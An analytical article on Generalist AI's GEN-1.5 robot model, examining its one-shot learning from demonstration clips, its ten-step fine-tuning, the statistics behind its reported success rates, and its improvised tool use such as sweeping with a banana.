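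The robot begins as soon as the clip is in the model's context window. In *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*, a report for the Russian science site N + 1, Фокин (2026) describes the test robot as stationary, with two arms, working with objects on a table. Generalist says skills learned from a prompt are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, though the robot can handle some disturbances and recover from some mistakes.

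Generalist does not say whether the operator also types an instruction, but it writes that the model has to infer the goal from the demonstration. This suggests that the clip is the only description of the task.

### The jump between the prompt and the present

Generalist AI pretrained GEN-1.5 only on continuous spans of activity, picked at random from the company's recordings. Within a span, each moment follows physically from the one before. For example, a gripper above the cup will be within a centimeter or so of the same place 10 milliseconds later, and a marker that lands in the cup stays there until someone takes it out.

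A physical prompt breaks this pattern. The clip ends just after a handheld gripper releases the marker into the cup. The next moment in the window shows a robot's empty gripper over a different table, where the marker is lying next to a cup of another size. No movement connects the two scenes, and Generalist says the training data contained no such jumps.

Even a recording of repetitive work does not contain this kind of break. A worker packing phones repeats the same motions, but the recording also shows the worker putting down the finished box and reaching for the next phone, so each repetition starts where the last one ended.

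The jump could make a model fail in two ways. It might ignore everything before the jump, since those objects and hands are no longer there. Or it might treat the demonstration as a finished job and go on to whatever people usually do next, such as moving the cup out of the way. To succeed, it has to use the demonstration as an example of what to do with the objects in front of it now.

During training, ICRT and RoboTTT both learned to use the material before the break to predict the actions after it.

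Paxton writes that the ability to use earlier video as a prompt does not seem to arise naturally in robot models, and that developers often have to train for it. GEN-1.5 would be an exception, but the evidence is Generalist's own description of its training, which outsiders cannot check without the data or the training code.

### Two prompts in one window

The window can hold more than one demonstration. Generalist put two separately recorded clips in it, one of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and one of someone taking out money. Neither clip showed how to get from one task to the other. The robot unzipped the pouch and went straight on to take out the money. Between the two tasks, it repositioned its arms, changed its grip and corrected errors, using movements that were in neither clip.

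Generalist published a video of this but no success rate. IoT Tech News (2026) lists both unzipping a pencil pouch and retrieving money from a purse among the ten test tasks. If each step succeeded independently at the ten-task average of 59%, both would succeed in roughly 35% of attempts, and five steps in a row would succeed in roughly 7%. The real figures could be higher or lower, since tasks differ in difficulty and the transition between steps may also cause failures.

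The example also doesn't show how the model orders the tasks. The pouch has to be open before the robot can take money out, so the scene forces the order. Once the pouch is open, the scene looks like the start of the second clip, and a policy that matches its current observation to the most similar moment in its prompts would start the second task without planning the whole sequence. BPP follows a single demonstration in roughly this way. A more informative test would use two tasks that can be done in either order, such as closing a book and stacking two cups, and check whether swapping the clips also swaps the order of the robot's actions.

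Generalist hopes that users will one day assemble long tasks from a library of short prompts, instead of recording each long task in full. The window currently limits how many prompts fit at once. Two 12-second clips or four 6-second clips leave 6 seconds for live observations, and three 12-second clips do not fit. For a longer job, an operator or a separate program would have to replace each clip as the robot finishes that step, as the operator did by hand in the live recording. The program would also need to detect when a step had succeeded.

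### Demonstrations from a simulator

A prompt can also be a recording of a simulated robot handling simulated objects. A person might steer the robot by remote control, or it might follow a script or a policy learned by trial and error in the simulator. Generalist placed one such recording in the context window, and a real robot then did the task.

Roboticists usually use "zero-shot sim-to-real transfer" differently, to mean training a policy on a task in simulation and then running it on a real robot without collecting real data for that task. This often fails because rendered images look different from camera images and simulated objects slide, bend and collide in simplified ways. A policy trained only in simulation may rely on those simplifications.

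GEN-1.5 did not train on the task in simulation or in the real world, and its pretraining contained no rendered video or simulated physics. Its skill at handling objects comes from real recordings, and the simulated clip only specifies what to do. If the simulator gets a block's friction wrong, the movements in the clip will be slightly off, but the real robot can still correct its grip using its own sensor data. Instant Policy, by Vosylius and Johns, had done the reverse, training mostly on simulated movements and then receiving real demonstrations.

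It is more surprising that the model could interpret the clip at all, since it had never processed a rendered image. It recognized enough of the simulated scene to apply the demonstration to real objects. Generalist reports that the behavior carried over to different hands and to objects in new positions and of new sizes. The company shows several real runs but gives no success rate. It also does not compare the results with those from a real demonstration of the same task, so it is hard to say how much the clip's artificial appearance reduces performance.

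Simulated prompts could save work, because a script can produce a new demonstration without anyone performing the task or resetting the table. But someone still has to build the simulated scene, which is fairly easy for a block and a bowl. It is much harder for a zipper or a folded sheet of paper, whose behavior depends on small contacts and how the material bends. Generalist limits the claim to "a subset of tasks".

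### Demonstrations with bare hands

The easiest method for the user needs no recording equipment. A person does the task by hand in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot copies it immediately afterward. IoT Tech News describes this as a separate test.

Such a demonstration contains much less information than a clip from the handheld grippers. The cameras show the person's hands, but they don't record the motion in a form that applies to a robot, or how far a gripper should close. Human fingers can also do things that a two-fingered gripper cannot, such as rolling a marker between thumb and forefinger, so the robot may need another way to get the same result. The robot that Finn and colleagues tested in 2017 also did worse with video alone, even though they had trained its network for that case.

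The robot's own record of those seconds may even be misleading. The robot presumably stays still while the person works, so the window would pair a video of someone moving a marker with a robot that does nothing. A policy that continued its recent actions would keep doing nothing. Jiang and colleagues' recordings had the same feature, but they trained RoboTTT on many examples in which the robot started working after the video ended.

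Somebody also has to put the objects back before the robot can start. If the window included this reset, it would show the person putting the marker into the cup and then taking it out, and the model would have to infer which action to copy. An operator could end the clip before the reset, but Generalist does not say whether anyone did.

The company says only that this works "in some cases". It gives no success rate, number of attempts or list of failed tasks.

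## How GEN-1.5 adapts its weights in one to ten gradient steps

GEN-1.5 learned new tasks through small changes to its weights before anyone tried prompting it. As pretraining went on, Generalist repeatedly fine-tuned the model on new tasks to see how few gradient steps were enough. At first hundreds of steps were enough, then tens, and finally one step on one minute of data. The team then tried zero steps, which led to physical prompts.

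It is unclear how much of this decline came from better pretraining. The model was improving, but the team was also trying fewer steps over time, and an earlier version might have worked with ten steps if the team had tested it. Testing saved copies of the model from different months on the same tasks would show how much pretraining contributed, but Generalist has not published such a comparison.

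### Ten steps on five minutes of data

The training program samples sequences from about 50 demonstrations of the new task and takes ten gradient steps. The learning rate and other settings are similar to those in pretraining, and Generalist did not tune them for quick adaptation. The company compares the procedure to test-time training, but GEN-1.5 takes its gradient steps before the robot starts, unlike RoboTTT, whose fast weights keep changing while the robot works.

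Ten steps gave the 83% average over ten tasks. In the most extreme test, GEN-1.5 took one step on one minute of data, or about ten demonstrations, and succeeded 66.5% of the time on a held-out task. Larger batches and higher learning rates improved the result. This makes sense because, with a single step, the model learns the task from only one batch, and the learning rate controls how far the weights move. A larger batch also averages over more moments, so a quirk in one recording has less influence on the gradient.

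The 66.5% figure comes from only one task, so it doesn't show that one gradient step beats a prompt, which averaged 59% across ten tasks. In some cases, a prompt worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations. If every attempt counted as either a success or a failure, Generalist would need at least 155 attempts to get a rate that rounds to 66.5%. That would be unusually many for one task, so the figure may include partial credit or average several experiments.

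### How many steps do other models need?

Generalist says earlier models typically trained for tens of thousands of steps, and some researchers still train for that long. Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained π0 for 60,000 steps on four assembly tasks.

Newer models can adapt much faster. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six robot models on simulated tasks from the four groups in the LIBERO benchmark. On two of these groups, each with ten tasks and more than 400 demonstrations, π0 reached 80% success after 2,000 steps and its successor π0.5 after 400. The two models share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, which supports Generalist's view that better pretraining lets a model adapt with less fine-tuning. But more pretraining data did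 not always help. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 learned three of the four groups from fewer demonstrations than N1.6 and N1.7, which had more pretraining data.

Step counts are also hard to compare unless the batches are the same size. Chand and Villa Floran used 48 samples per batch, so 400 steps processed 19,200 samples. Ten steps would process the same number with 1,920 samples per batch. Generalist does not give its batch size, so the number of steps alone doesn't show how much computation GEN-1.5 saves. Its advantage is less obvious in the number of demonstrations it needs. π0.5 reached about 94% on the easiest group of simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations shared among ten tasks, although simulated tasks are more uniform than real ones.

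*Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (Yan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with far less pretraining than GEN-1.5, about 100 hours of everyday activity recorded with smart glasses. The researchers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on five human demonstrations of each new task. Across four tasks, the robot never succeeded with fine-tuning alone, but it succeeded 83% of the time when the researchers also pulled its predicted movements toward those in the most similar demonstration. The limited pretraining may explain why fine-tuning achieved so little, but the policy also had only a tenth as many demonstrations as GEN-1.5 and had to transfer movements from human hands to robot hands with fingers.

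### How a change of 0.15% can matter

On held-out tasks, ten gradient steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. Fine-tuning GEN-1 for new tools changed that model's weights more than 16 times as much, if Generalist used the same measure as in July.

Such a small change can still have a large effect when it is spread over many weights. Consider a single unit that multiplies each of a million inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

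$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i,\qquad N=1{,}000{,}000$$

Let every input be +1 or −1 and every weight +0.001 or −0.001, with no relation between their signs. Most of the terms cancel, and the output typically has a size of about $0.001\sqrt{N}=1$. Suppose the output is −0.5 and the correct value is 1. The gradient of the squared error for weight $w_i$ is $2(y-1)x_i=-3x_i$, so one step with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ changes the weight by $\Delta w_i=1.5\times10^{-6}\,x_i$. This is only 0.15% of the weight's size. But each change has the same sign as its input, so the effects add up instead of canceling:

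$$\Delta y=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta w_i x_i=10^6\times1.5\times10^{-6}=1.5$$

The output moves from −0.5 to exactly 1. If the changes had random signs, it would move by only about 0.0015. The gradient step would move the output for an unrelated input by about 0.0015, so a step can change what a network does in one situation and barely affect what it does in another.

Units in real networks have fewer inputs. In this example, a relative change of $\varepsilon$ in the weights changes the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ times its typical size, where $N$ is the number of inputs. With 4,096 inputs, a 0.15% change in the weights changes the output by roughly 10% of its typical size. But in a deep network, the changes in many layers can build on one another. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that a gradient step on one example lines up with the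 input in this way, and extends the analysis to several steps and examples.

The 0.15% figure is still weaker evidence than it seems, because ten steps may not be able to move the weights much further. Many large networks train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) notes that Adam moves each trainable number by about the learning rate at every step. If a typical weight is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.000003, ten steps in the same direction change the weight by 0.15%, whatever the data contains. These numbers are illustrative, and Generalist does not name its training algorithm. But ten steps on useless data might move the weights about as far, so the change is interesting only because the robot performs well afterward.

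### A different direction for each task

Generalist also compared the weights after fine-tuning on different tasks. It treated each set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, then measured the distances between the points. In a two-dimensional plot that approximates those distances, the pretrained model is at the center and the weights for each task lie in a different direction from it.

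The map suggests that fine-tuning makes changes specific to each task. If the model mainly needed one general adjustment, such as getting used to the robot's arms, the tasks would all lie in roughly the same direction. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) supports this idea. Its method uses a few demonstrations to find the parts of a robot model most relevant to a task, and fine-tuning only those parts worked better than adapting the same weights for every task.

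But in a space with so many dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. With a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00003, where 0 means perpendicular. The weight changes from two rounds of fine-tuning on the same task could therefore point in quite different directions just because the rounds sampled different sequences. A better test would fine-tune the model twice on one task, using separate recordings, and check whether the two weight changes are closer to each other than to those for other tasks.

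### Does fine-tuning only remind the model?

Generalist takes the small weight change as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges existing knowledge instead of building new representations, so it compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

Research on language models had pointed in this direction in 2020. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, kept the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ fixed and trained only a short list of $d$ numbers, $z$. A fixed random projection $P$ spread these numbers over the whole network:

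$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

They defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ that gave 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For one language model with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. As they pretrained another model, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling, even though pretraining never used those tasks. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers. Pretraining therefore seems to leave less for fine-tuning to do, which fits Generalist's explanation.

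However, intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the weights have to move, while Generalist measured how far they moved. The size of a change doesn't determine how many directions it involves, so even a tiny change can involve thousands.

Robot models also seem to need more directions than language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change in each weight matrix to a chosen number of independent directions, called the rank. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, found that a language model nearly matched full fine-tuning at a rank of 4 or 8, but π0 needed about 128. Fine-tuning π0 for an arm missing from its pretraining data also took more directions than fine-tuning it for a familiar arm. When Ferchau and colleagues adapted π0 to a new robot and workspace, they found a rank of 32 sufficient, but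 only if they put no rank limit on changes to the part of π0 that processes images. Freezing that part cut the average share of each task that the robot completed from 74% to 14%.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller update. They trained just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning, which raised a language model's score on math word problems from 76% to 91%. When the model learned from example solutions instead, which is closer to how GEN-1.5 learns from demonstrations, the gain was only 7 percentage points rather than 15. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) points out that imitation can also teach behavior a model would almost never produce by itself, because it raises the probability of the demonstrated actions no matter how low it was before.

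*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the clearest example of reminding. In its experiments, π0 learned a task and then got worse at it while learning the next one. Retraining restored its earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original number of steps. On three of the four groups of tasks, a small policy without pretraining needed more steps to relearn a task than to learn it the first time. A robot can therefore stop performing a skill while its weights still contain most of what the skill requires. But π0 had already trained on exactly those tasks, and outsiders don't know how closely GEN-1.5's pretraining data resembled its test tasks.

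Generalist's experiments also offer some support. In at least one of them, the five minutes of data consisted of human demonstrations, so the gradient steps could not teach the model how the robot's arms respond. The model must already have been able to control them, perhaps helped by the similarity between the handheld and robot grippers.

However, learning a task from little data does not prove that the model already had the skill. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on one demonstration of each new simulated task. Average success rose from 26.7% to 41.7% for π0.5 and from 3.8% to 40.7% for GR00T N1.5. But their own system reached 62.7% with one demonstration and no robot pretraining. It combines a standard image-processing network with a model pretrained to predict numbers in tables,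 so its knowledge of the movements must have come from the demonstration.

Generalist could test its explanation by removing everything similar to a task from the pretraining data and checking whether ten gradient steps are still enough. GEN-1.5's success rate without a prompt or fine-tuning would also be useful. If the model already tends to put loose objects into containers, it needs little adjustment to put a marker into a cup.

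### What weight distance cannot show

A tiny weight change doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other skills. In a small image-recognition experiment in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), some networks forgot a lot after small weight changes, and some didn't forget even after large ones. Measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the network's outputs on the new task accounted for 96%.

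The link with outputs was weaker in language models, where output change accounted for 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in a separate set of language-model experiments, so output change is also an imperfect measure.

Distance also counts useful and useless changes equally. When Ferchau and colleagues fully fine-tuned π0, the 32 main directions accounted for only about 57% of the squared weight change in the analyzed layers of the part that generates actions, and about 37% in the corresponding layers of the vision-language part. Yet LoRA with a rank of 32 performed about as well. Much of the movement in full fine-tuning may therefore have been unnecessary.

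According to *RARA* (2026), fine-tuning a robot policy on a few demonstrations can distort what it learned in pretraining and make it less reliable in unfamiliar situations. A method that limits this distortion and uses similar recordings from pretraining to guide fine-tuning raised average success by 9.5 percentage points in familiar conditions and 13.6 points in unfamiliar ones.

Generalist has not reported how well GEN-1.5 does other tasks after ten gradient steps on a new task. An easy first check would be to run the model on recordings of unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning and compare the actions it predicts.

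## What the 59% and 83% success rates measure, and how they compare with GEN-1's 99%

GEN-1.5's average success rates of 59% with a prompt and 83% after ten gradient steps are the main evidence that it can learn quickly across a range of tasks. Generalist measured both on ten tasks and reports standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

### Ten short tasks

IoT Tech News names all ten tasks: twisting the lid off a glass jar, unzipping a pencil pouch, opening a book cover, taking money out of a purse, sweeping up trash with a brush, pushing a cube into a bowl with a brush, stacking two cups, folding paper, turning a phone upside down and removing a vacuum pad.

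The tasks are short and simple, but they involve quite different materials and movements, and at least one, working a zipper, is a task that other robots have failed. But none seems to require pushing a part into a tight hole, pouring a liquid or remembering something the cameras can't show.

Generalist does not explain how it chose the ten tasks. The first example in its announcement, putting a marker into a cup, isn't among them, so the company tried at least one other task. If it tried thirty and reported the ten that went best, 59% would overstate how often the model would succeed at a customer's task. Generalist writes that it didn't deliberately put the test tasks in the pretraining data. That rules out one kind of unfair preparation, but recordings from thousands of homes probably include many jars and zippers anyway.

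### One demonstration against about fifty

The rise from 59% to 83% can't be attributed to changing the weights alone, because the fine-tuned model also had about 50 demonstrations to learn from, while the prompted model had one. Fifty recordings show the jar in many positions and the lid coming off in slightly different ways. With only one recording, the model has little evidence of which details matter, and the demonstration itself may be clumsy.

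Generalist could separate the two effects by taking ten gradient steps on a single demonstration, or by putting several demonstrations of the same task in the context window, where four six-second clips would fit. In Vosylius and Johns's test with differently shaped objects, going from one demonstration to four raised success from 40% to 90% without changing the weights, so more examples in the prompt might close much of the gap. Generalist's two-clip prompt doesn't test this because it combined different tasks.

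Generalist also found that a prompt sometimes beat one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations, which is closer to a fair comparison. This suggests that a model may be able to use information from a recording in its context that a few small weight changes don't yet capture. But the company doesn't identify these cases or give the margins. It also used an untuned learning rate, so better settings might have reversed some of the comparisons.

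### How precise are the averages?

The text of the announcement does not include the number of attempts per task or a definition of the standard deviations. The standard deviations probably measure how far the success rates of the ten tasks spread around their average. They cannot measure the variation between single attempts, because if each attempt counts as 0 or 1 and 59% succeed, that standard deviation would have to be $\sqrt{0.59\times0.41}$, or 49 points.

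On that reading, a 95% confidence interval for the one-shot average is

$$59 \pm 2.26\times\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}}\;\approx\;59\pm 7$$

or about 52% to 66%. The factor 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the small number of tasks. The same calculation gives about 77% to 89% after ten gradient steps.

The improvement also looks solid. Its uncertainty depends on how much each task improved, which we can't tell from the two averages. But even in the least favorable case, where the tasks that did best with a prompt did worst after fine-tuning, the 95% interval for the average improvement would be about 10 to 38 points.

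If the standard deviation measures the spread across the ten tasks, as it seems to, it also limits how badly any one task can have gone. None of ten numbers can be more than three standard deviations from their average, so every task must have had a one-shot success rate between 29% and 89%, and a rate of at least 56% after ten steps. This is good evidence of breadth, because a 59% average could otherwise have come from six perfect tasks and four complete failures.

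Individual tasks are harder to judge, because chance makes their success rates differ even when the tasks are equally hard. If the true success rate is $p$ and the robot makes $n$ attempts, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Attempts per task | Spread from chance alone at 59% | Spread from chance alone at 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 17 points |
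| 10 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 4 points |

If Generalist ran 20 attempts per task, chance alone would produce about as much variation in success rates as it reports. The jar and book cover tasks could be equally difficult, and a ranking of the ten tasks would mean very little. With 100 attempts per task, most of the variation would come from real differences between tasks.

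Generalist doesn't give the number of attempts per task, but it was probably more than five. With only five, a spread as small as the table's 10 points would occur in about one evaluation in a hundred. Partial credit could also explain the small spread, if Generalist gave it.

On a less favorable reading, which Generalist has not ruled out, the 10 points are the uncertainty of the ten-task average. The 95% interval for the 59% rate would then run from about 39% to 79%. It would overlap with the fine-tuned model's interval, which would start at about 65%.

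All these intervals also depend on the ten tasks being a random sample from a larger set. If Generalist picked the tasks because they seemed suitable, the intervals apply only to similar tasks, and more attempts at the same ten would not change that.

### Would the robot have done it anyway?

GEN-1.5 might do some of the ten tasks without a demonstration, because the objects on the table can suggest what to do. It might open a closed book if nothing else were on the table. If it was pretrained on many hours of people tidying up, it might also sweep a cube into a bowl when it saw them with a brush. The announcement's text gives no success rate without a demonstration, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 59% comes from the demonstration. The demonstration would add 54 points if GEN-1.5 averaged 5% without one, but only 14 points if it averaged 45%.

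GPT-3's results show why it matters to test a model without examples too. On analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, GPT-3 answered 59.1% correctly with one example, almost exactly GEN-1.5's average. When Brown and colleagues gave it no examples, it still answered 53.7% correctly, so the example added little. In their symbol-removal puzzle, one example raised accuracy from 8% to 45%. GEN-1.5 may well depend on its prompt as heavily as GPT-3 did in that puzzle, but Generalist hasn't reported its success rate without one.

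Changing the demonstration while keeping the scene the same would be an even better test. Suppose the table holds a book and two cups. A robot that uses the demonstration should stack the cups when given a clip of someone stacking them, and open the book when given a clip of someone opening it. If it did the same thing with either clip, the scene would be determining its behavior. Fu and colleagues recorded their training data in scenes with several possible tasks for much the same reason. The announcement does not describe the other objects on the table during Generalist's tests.

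GEN-1.5 accepts language, so Generalist could also have prompted it with typed instructions such as "unzip the pouch". Language worked better than demonstrations in some of the RoboTTT and BPP tests. If typed instructions gave GEN-1.5 a 70% success rate on these ten tasks, few people would bother to record a demonstration, though the one-shot result would still be scientifically interesting.

A fourth comparison would be to replay the recorded gripper path without any feedback. Generalist writes that the model has to cope with new initial conditions, but gives no figure for how far the objects had moved since the demonstration. Replay would almost certainly fail if the jar had moved 20 cm, but it might still open a book cover if the book had moved only 1 cm.

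The text of the announcement also leaves out who judged the attempts, whether that person knew which method the robot was using, and how long the robot had to finish. Judges would rarely disagree about whether a jar is open, but they could disagree about whether a crooked paper fold counts as a success. Knowing the method could also bias a judge, and the company used blind comparisons to avoid this for GEN-0. The time limit matters because GEN-1.5 can correct its own mistakes, so it would probably do better with a minute than with ten seconds.

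The success rates would also be easier to interpret if we knew whether each task was tested with one demonstration clip or several. Twenty attempts from twenty different clips would be closer to what a user can expect from their first recorded demonstration than twenty attempts from a single well-chosen clip, which would measure how well GEN-1.5 follows that clip.

### Is this like GPT-3?

Generalist's comparison with GPT-3 has more basic problems than the doubtful origin of the 45% and 65% averages it gives for that model.

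The two groups use "few-shot" differently. In the GPT-3 experiments, it means that all the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate method, which they chose not to test. By their definitions, GEN-1.5's 83% is a fine-tuning result and has no counterpart among GPT-3's scores. Only the one-shot results are left to compare, and even their setups differ, because GPT-3 received a written description of the task along with the example, while GEN-1.5 apparently had only the demonstration.

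Random guessing would score 20% on the SAT analogies, which have five answer choices each. A robot moving at random would almost never unzip a pouch, so in this respect 59% on physical tasks is more impressive than 59% on a multiple-choice test. But the GPT-3 results are much more precise. Each word puzzle used 10,000 words, so chance could shift the 45% score for removing symbols by only about one percentage point either way.

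A better parallel is GPT-3's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. GPT-3 scored 58.2% with no examples, 68.9% with one and 73.2% with 32, while the best fine-tuned model of the time scored 89.0%. The robot results similarly rise from GEN-1.5's prompt to its ten-step fine-tuning to GEN-1's full post-training, although they come from different sets of tasks. This supports Generalist's analogy as a description of the general pattern, but it doesn't indicate that GEN-1.5 is as capable at physical tasks as GPT-3 was at language.

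### From an hour of data to a few seconds

GEN-1.5 needs far less data per task than GEN-1, but its success rates are lower.

| Model and method | Data per task | Gradient steps | Success | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1, full post-training | About one hour of robot data | Not stated | 99% | Three longer tasks |
| GEN-1.5, ten steps | Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% | Ten short tasks |
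| GEN-1.5, one step | One minute, about 10 demonstrations | 1 | 66.5% | One task |
| GEN-1.5, physical prompt | 3 to 12 seconds, one demonstration | 0 | 59% | Ten short tasks |

An hour is 12 times as long as five minutes and 300 to 1,200 times as long as a prompt of 3 to 12 seconds. The success rate falls along with the amount of data, so these ratios don't show that GEN-1.5 learns hundreds of times as efficiently as GEN-1.

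The last failures are usually the hardest to remove. Going from 59% to 83% cuts failures from 41 to 17 per 100 attempts, a factor of 2.4, while going from 83% to 99% cuts them from 17 to one. GEN-1 might have reached 83% on these ten tasks after a few minutes of data and needed the rest of the hour for the remaining 16 points, or it might have needed the whole hour to reach 83%. We can't tell which, because Generalist has not reported results for GEN-1 on the ten short tasks or for GEN-1.5 on the three longer ones.

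The tasks also differ. GEN-1's tasks of servicing a robot vacuum, folding a cardboard box and packing a phone each involve several actions in order, and one mistake can spoil the result. Removing a vacuum pad, one of GEN-1.5's tasks, sounds like a single step of servicing the vacuum. The methods differ too. GEN-1's post-training included reinforcement learning and human guidance, so the hour of robot data may not be a full measure of the effort involved.

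To show that GEN-1.5 is more data-efficient than GEN-1, Generalist would have to measure how much data each model needs to reach the same success rate on the same tasks. Generalist made this kind of comparison for GEN-1, which in some tests matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, but it gives no equivalent number for GEN-1.5.

The technology site tbreak suggests that if one-shot learning works in real deployments, preparing a robot for a task could take minutes of demonstration instead of months of programming. Users can already try a task that quickly, but with a 59% success rate, few could leave the robot unsupervised. Generalist presents the prompt as a fast way to reach a base level of performance, which further training can improve.

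The robot might supply some of the data for that training. At a 59% success rate, it would need about 85 attempts to record 50 successes, which is the number of demonstrations the ten-step method uses. Someone would still have to close the book or put the lid back on the jar after each success, and sort the successes from the failures. Generalist does not report trying this with GEN-1.5.

### What happens over several steps

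Most useful jobs consist of several short tasks, so failures compound. The table below assumes that every task must succeed and that one task's outcome does not affect the next.

| Steps in the job | 59% per step | 83% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 83% | 99% |
| 2 | 35% | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 21% | 57% | 97% |
| 5 | 7% | 39% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 16% | 90% |

A ten-step job would succeed about once in 200 attempts if each step succeeded 59% of the time, and about nine times in ten if each step succeeded 99% of the time. The gap between GEN-1.5 and GEN-1 is probably wider than it looks in the table, because GEN-1's 99% covers whole tasks. If folding a box took five equally difficult steps, each would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time for the whole task to reach 99%.

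In practice, the steps won't be independent. Poor lighting or a badly placed camera, for example, can make every step harder. Suppose the robot succeeds at 90% of steps in half of all rooms and at 28% in the other half, which still averages 59%. It would then complete a five-step job about 30% of the time instead of 7%, because nearly all the successes would come from the easier rooms. Dependence can also lower the success rate. A robot that stacks two cups slightly off center has succeeded at that step, but the third cup may then knock the stack over.

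Retries change the numbers even more. If the robot can notice a failure and try the step once more with the same chance of success, its success rate for that step rises from 59% to

$$1-(1-0.59)^2 = 1-0.41^2 \approx 0.83$$

which happens to equal the average after ten gradient steps. A second retry would raise it to 93%. For tasks like opening a book cover, where a failed attempt usually does no harm, adding a reliable way to detect failure could therefore help as much as 50 more demonstrations. It would help less with folding paper, because a bad crease stays in the sheet. The benefit would also be smaller if GEN-1.5's 59% already includes attempts in which the robot missed, tried again and succeeded, or if whatever caused the first failure, such as an unclear prompt, also causes the second.

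## Actions that nobody demonstrated

Generalist's videos show how GEN-1.5 completed its tasks, which a success rate doesn't measure. In several videos, it reached the goal by a method that wasn't in its demonstrations, and in some it did more than the goal required.

In the best-known example, Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl, then replaced the brush with other objects. The robot swept the block with a banana, but changed its method when given a dustpan. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes how the robot used its other hand to push the block onto the dustpan, then lifted the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl. The robot received no typed instructions.

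Scooping with the dustpan is more impressive than sweeping with the banana. A banana is long and easy to grip, and it can sweep a block with nearly the same motion as a brush, so a policy that picked up whatever lay near the block and repeated the demonstrated motion would look just as inventive. Repeating the motion wouldn't work for scooping, which needs different contacts in a different order.

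| What the robot did | What the demonstrations showed | How Generalist adapted the model |
|---|---|---|
| Swept a block with a banana | Sweeping with a brush | Fine-tuning on five minutes of data |
| Scooped up the block with a dustpan | Sweeping with a brush | Fine-tuning on five minutes of data |
| Took a sheet of paper off the bowl, and sometimes put it back | Putting a block into an uncovered bowl | Fine-tuning, one gradient step on five minutes of data |
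| Freed a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips, using the other hand | Not described | Fine-tuning |
| Sometimes turned a jar lid with two hands | Turning it with one hand | Fine-tuning |
| Sometimes sorted blocks by color or category | Putting one block into one bowl | Fine-tuning |
| Twisted the lids off unfamiliar cups and bottles | Twisting the lid off a jar | Fine-tuning, ten steps on five minutes of data |
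| Changed grip and switched hands between two tasks | Each task separately | Two physical prompts, no fine-tuning |

Only the last case, the pencil pouch and the money, involved prompting. News coverage tends to present the banana together with one-shot learning, which makes this easy to miss. Фокин's report, for example, has a headline about the banana and a subtitle about learning from a single demonstration, although its text correctly explains that the banana behavior came after five minutes of training data. Generalist says that prompted skills can also improvise, but it describes no prompted robot that picked up a substitute tool or cleared an obstacle.

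### Looking for the same actions in the pretraining data

Five minutes of data is short enough to watch in full, so Generalist can be sure it contains no dustpan. The skill must have come from pretraining, either directly or as a new combination of things the model learned there.

To look for similar activities, Generalist ran a nearest-neighbor language search over 1,891,392 scenes. It doesn't describe the procedure. In a typical search of this kind, every scene has a written description, and software converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning. It does the same with the query, then ranks the scenes by a measure such as cosine similarity:

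$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ is the vector for the query and $v$ is the vector for a scene. This is the cosine of the angle between them, so descriptions with similar meanings score close to 1. "Brushing crumbs into a dish" would score high against "sweeping a block into a bowl", even though they share few words.

Generalist reports that the closest scenes in the pretraining data were not much like the task. As far as it knows, nobody in that data used a dustpan this way, so the robot was probably not reproducing a recording of the same job.

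However, a language search compares descriptions instead of movements. A cook who pushes chopped onions onto the blade of a wide knife and tips them into a pan makes nearly the same sequence of contacts as the robot with the dustpan. The scene's description might be "cooking dinner", and even a precise one would mention onions and knives rather than a dustpan. Short descriptions also leave out most of what happens in a busy scene, so a search could miss someone using a dustpan for three seconds while cleaning a kitchen.

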